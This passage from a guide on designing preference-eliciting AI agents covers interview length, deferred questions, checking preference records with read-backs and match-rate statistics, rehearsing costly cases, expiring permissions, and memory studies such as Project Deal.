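VISTA stops when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information that the best first question offered, so it needs no dollar figures. On recorded World Values Survey answers from people in the United States and Britain, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement from the full set of answers. The rule is convenient for a first interview, when the agent doesn't know what decisions are coming, but it can't show whether the improvement was worth asking even 6% of the questions.

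A designer should also guard against two errors that would make an interview too short. The agent may stop because no single question looks worthwhile, as with Boutilier's prizes, so it should first check whether two questions would be worthwhile together. It may also count an answer's value only for the current booking, although an answer such as a seat preference can serve many trips.

The principal should be able to leave at any point, even if the calculation favors another question. Microsoft's design guidance advises teams to keep such sessions short, ask for the minimum, and let people continue without finishing. When a principal stops after two questions, the agent also learns something about how burdensome they would find a third.

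### Questions to leave for later

Some questions are better to ask once the agent knows it needs the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that tries to act first and asks a targeted question if the attempt fails because information is missing. For example, such an agent would ask for a passport number when it can't complete a booking form without one.

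It makes sense to save a question for later when the chance of needing the answer, multiplied by the cost of interrupting the principal, is less than the cost of asking now. Suppose a question costs 50 cents during the interview and $5 as an interruption. If a self-transfer is the best option on one trip in 20, waiting to ask about self-transfers has an expected cost of 25 cents, so the agent should wait. The agent should ask about early departures now if they come up on half of all trips, because the expected cost of waiting is then $2.50.

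Waiting to ask also helps when the answer depends on the circumstances. A principal can say much more easily whether they would take a 6 a.m. flight once they know which morning it is. But waiting only works if the agent can reach the principal and notices that it needs to ask. An empty field in a form shows the agent that information is missing, but nothing similar prompts it to ask before it gives a stranger the principal's address. Questions about limits and irreversible actions therefore belong in the first interview, even though the agent may never need the answers.

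## Checking the answers before the agent acts on them

Even a smooth interview can leave the agent with a wrong or incomplete record. In Anthropic's Project Deal, in December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The interviews took less than ten minutes. Each person's answers became the instructions for a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents haggled with one another on Slack. Nobody could step in once trading started, and the agents never checked a deal with the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

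Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one man's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but didn't know he had the board, and no amount of testing his taste in snowboards would have revealed that.

### What people didn't notice

Some participants told Claude to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. They also didn't make items more likely to sell or help buyers pay less. The prices people gave in the interview seem to have mattered more than the tone they asked for, so figures are the most important answers to check.

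Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than the Claude Opus 4.5 used in the real market. People made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Items that sold in both markets fetched $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller, and the median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

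People with the weaker model did worse but didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale where 4 was the balanced midpoint, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But a person who is pleased with a $38 sale can't know that another agent would have got $65. A principal who likes the flight the agent booked may likewise never learn about the one it passed over, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the interview worked.

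Project Deal was a pilot with volunteers who work for the company that makes Claude. They traded cheap belongings with coworkers, using budgets the company supplied. Every agent worked from an interview, so the experiment can't show how much the interviews helped.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured more directly what an agent learns from a short interview. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and ranked ten books. Their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. In an earlier test of travel planning, *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), even the best model drew out only about 30% of simulated users' preferences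 by asking.

A designer can look for such gaps before the agent spends any money, with five checks:

1. Read the preference record back to the principal and let them correct it.
2. Mark each entry as something the principal said, the agent inferred, or the agent assumed.
3. Give the principal some new choices and calculate the match rate.
4. Compare the match rate with that of an agent that has no information, and with how often the principal repeats their own choices.
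5. Rehearse a few cases in which a mistake would be expensive.

### Reading the record back

The agent should read each entry back as something it will do. The principal is more likely to notice a mistake in "I'd spend up to $400 more on a flight that's eight hours shorter" than in "An hour is worth $50 to you", which is easy to agree with but hard to picture.

Even so, a "yes" is weak evidence that the agent's description is right. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. People presumably know their own tastes better than an analyst knows the right answer to a debatable technical question. But if experts defer this much in their own field, a traveler may well accept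 a plausible description of how they like to fly.

For an important entry, the agent can ask the principal, "When would you not want me to follow this?" instead of only asking them to agree. The answer might reveal that the principal would spend $400 on a shorter flight only when their employer is paying.

A company can also test whether its read-back catches mistakes. It could recruit volunteers, tell them some records may contain deliberate errors, and count how many errors they find. The warning will make them more careful than usual, so if they still miss half the errors, ordinary users probably miss more.

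### Said, inferred or assumed

Every entry should show where it came from. For our principal, part of the record might look like this:

| Entry | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before buying a nonrefundable fare over $100 | Said | The principal's own figure, after judging four invented cases |
| Saving an hour is worth $50 to $65 | Inferred | Three choices between invented flights |
| An overnight layover is worth $40 to avoid | Inferred | One choice, made the day the principal first thought about layovers |
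| Leaving at 6 a.m. is fine | Assumed | Most people who buy cheap fares don't mind |

Without the labels, all four entries look equally reliable. The inferred ones need particular care because language models often misread hints. *AlpsBench* (2026), which used real conversations between people and language models, found that models had difficulty interpreting what users implied about themselves and handling changes in their preferences.

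The label should also determine what the agent may do with an entry. The agent can use an inference to choose between two flights within its spending limit, but not to raise the limit. It should mention any assumption that affects a booking. When the principal confirms an inference, the agent should relabel it "inferred, then confirmed" rather than "said", since agreeing with a suggestion takes much less thought than making the statement oneself.

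### How little twelve choices prove

The next check is whether the agent can predict choices that weren't part of the interview. For each new pair of flights, the agent records which one it would pick, and then the principal chooses without seeing the agent's pick. The pairs should resemble trips the principal takes. Some should be hard, because an agent with almost any record would look good on easy pairs, as both agents did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

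Suppose the agent matches the principal on nine pairs out of twelve. Its match rate is 75%, but it could easily have scored higher or lower with a different twelve pairs. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying match rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of choices, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 12, the interval is (0.910 ± 0.293)/1.320, or about 47% to 91%, so the agent could be anywhere from no better than a coin toss to excellent.

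Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side would take around 70 choices, which few travelers would sit through. But the agent can collect more evidence during ordinary use. Whenever it shows the principal two or three flights without recommending one, it can record its prediction beforehand and add the result to the test.

### What to compare the match rate with

A match rate means little without a baseline. In the lottery experiment, an agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. An agent with that accuracy would match at least nine of twelve choices about 35% of the time, so our agent's nine matches are weak evidence that it learned anything from the interview.

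The designer should therefore run a second agent, without the preference record, on the same pairs. The test is more efficient if it uses only pairs on which the agents pick different flights, because the other pairs can't show which agent is better. If the record were worthless, the principal would side with each agent about half the time, and the agent with the record would win ten or more of twelve such pairs only about 2% of the time. But these pairs are unusual, so the score doesn't measure how often the agent will be right in ordinary use.

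The other comparison is with how consistently the principal chooses. A few days later, the agent shows the principal some of the pairs again with the options in the opposite order. If the principal switches from one flight to the other, the agent's earlier failure to match the principal's choice on that pair may not have been a mistake.

The survey simulations by Park, Zou and colleagues show how the two comparisons work together. The two-hour interview, at 69.4%, closed half of the gap between guessing the most common answer (59.3%) and people's own consistency (79.5%):

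(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.5

Dividing by 79.5 raises the 69.4 to a more impressive-sounding 87%, but it also raises the score for guessing the most common answer, with no interview, to 75%.

An agent can match a person's choices more often than the person repeats them, so the person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on the agent's accuracy. Suppose someone choosing between two flights picks the one they prefer 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. Asked twice, they will make the same choice both times in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, while an agent that knew their preferences perfectly would match 90% of their choices. Remembering their first answers can also make people look more consistent than they are.

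Four repeated choices are far too few to calculate one principal's consistency, but a company can combine the results from many users. For a single principal, a reversal is more useful as a sign of something unsettled that the agent should ask about. The agent shouldn't just ask the principal whether it knows them well, since people in the lottery experiment were little better than chance at judging which agent knew them better.

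### Rehearsing the expensive cases

The match rate counts a $5 mistake and a $450 mistake equally. An agent could miss three near ties and cost the principal almost nothing, while another that got eleven choices right could buy a useless nonrefundable ticket on the twelfth. The agent should therefore also rehearse cases in which it could do serious damage, without access to real money or accounts. These cases follow from the limits our principal set:

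| Case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A $280 refundable fare comes to $315 with the bag fee | Ask, because the total is over $300 |
| "What would it cost to cancel my flight?" | Find out the terms and cancel nothing |
| A travel website requests the principal's bank login | Refuse |
| A $450 nonrefundable fare will rise at midnight, and the principal didn't answer a call at 9:30 | Let the fare go |

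The second case is the request that Instinct misread. The principal doesn't need to be present, because they have already settled the right answers, and the agent should pass every case.

Passing one rehearsal isn't enough, because agents can handle the same task differently each time. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents shopping, delivery and travel tasks for simulated users and ran each task four times. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded at least once on 66% of the tasks but all four times on only 34%. The designer should therefore run each rehearsal many times and vary the wording. If an agent passes all *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so passing 60 runs puts that limit at about 5%.

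That is still a lot for an action that could empty a bank account. A payment card with a fixed spending limit protects against the worst cases better than any number of rehearsals.

### When an entry should expire

Some entries are valid only while the situation they describe lasts. The date of a meeting is useless after the trip, and if a person said "no long flights until my back is better," the agent should ask about their back before the next long flight.

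For preferences with no obvious end date, the agent can weigh the risk that the entry is out of date. If a preference has a 2% chance of changing each month, the chance that it has changed after *t* months is 1 − 0.98^t. If acting on an outdated entry would cost the principal $40 and asking costs $5, the agent should ask once that chance passes 5/40, or 12.5%, which happens after nearly seven months. The 2% is only an illustration, and a company would have to estimate the real rate by asking its users the same questions again over time.

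An entry the principal formed during the interview, such as the one about overnight layovers, is due for review sooner, after their first layover.

Permissions should expire with age, but limits should stay in force until the principal says otherwise. For example, when permission to spend $300 without asking gets old, the agent should go back to asking. An outdated entry then leads to an extra question or a missed bargain rather than an unwanted purchase.

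### Corrections during use

Suppose the agent proposes a shorter flight for $200 more, and the principal says, "No, I only paid for speed last time because it was a work trip." The agent should drop the flight, then ask whether the principal wants to set a separate figure for personal travel. The figure of $50 to $65 an hour came from choices the principal may have made with an employer's money in mind, so the agent should recheck everything it inferred from those choices.

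The new entry should include the date, the principal's words, and the trips it covers. The agent should mark the old entry as replaced, because it may act on either one if both stay active. It should also rerun any rehearsals the change affects.

The agent can apply a correction that tightens a limit immediately, but it needs to confirm one that loosens a limit, because someone who says "fine, just book it" while running for a train hasn't given standing permission to spend $700. The agent also shouldn't treat a lack of corrections as approval, since people in Project Deal accepted worse results without realizing it.

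### What agents remember

A corrected record helps only if the agent uses it months later. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn how people want an assistant to work with them, such as when to ask for confirmation. They created four simulated users from anonymized television characters, each with 14 preferences that could differ between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four simulated months, the users revealed their preferences only by reacting to what the agent did, and five of each user's preferences changed. The agents then had to choose the right setting for each preference. Random guessing would have been right 45% of the time.

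| What the agent had | Right setting | Right both before and after a change | Right for both work and personal life, when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | 11% | 22% |
| Memories retrieved by search (three systems) | 50% | 11–15% | 20–22% |
| A summary file that the agent read in full | 59% | 25% | 14% |
| The correct preference | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The three search systems barely helped. In a sample of cases, they retrieved a relevant preference 7 times out of 334, while the summary file contained one in 60 out of 111. The searches mostly returned events from earlier sessions. One user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. All three systems had stored the objection, but none retrieved it when the agent next had to decide whether to send another.

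These results support using a short record that the agent reads in full before it acts. But the summary file did worse than no memory when a user wanted different things at work and at home, because agents often applied a preference from one setting to the other. Each entry should therefore list the situations it covers.

Even a correct record doesn't guarantee the right action. *VitaBench 2.0* tested agents on tasks for 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appeared, changed or lapsed between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 50% when it could read a user's whole history, 45% when it kept its own notes, and 43% when it searched past records. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the users' true preferences, the Claude models still averaged only 51%. Agents often picked popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user. Choosing a setting from a short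 list, as in the previous study, is probably much easier than completing an order that must satisfy several preferences at once. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so a designer should test the current model before drawing conclusions about it.

Agents also keep using information that is no longer true. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, found this often in four language models and six memory systems, and proposed a score that penalizes it:

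Score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

*P* is the share of current facts that the agent's answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked. Suppose a booking should use three current entries and ignore one old one. An agent that uses all four scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, but it would score 1 on a test that checked only for the current entries.

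Even 0.75 is too generous for an outdated permission. The designer should count any use of one as a failure. If our principal lowers the amount the agent may spend without asking from $300 to $150, the designer can wait a week, start a new session with test accounts, and offer the agent a refundable $200 fare. The agent should ask before booking it.
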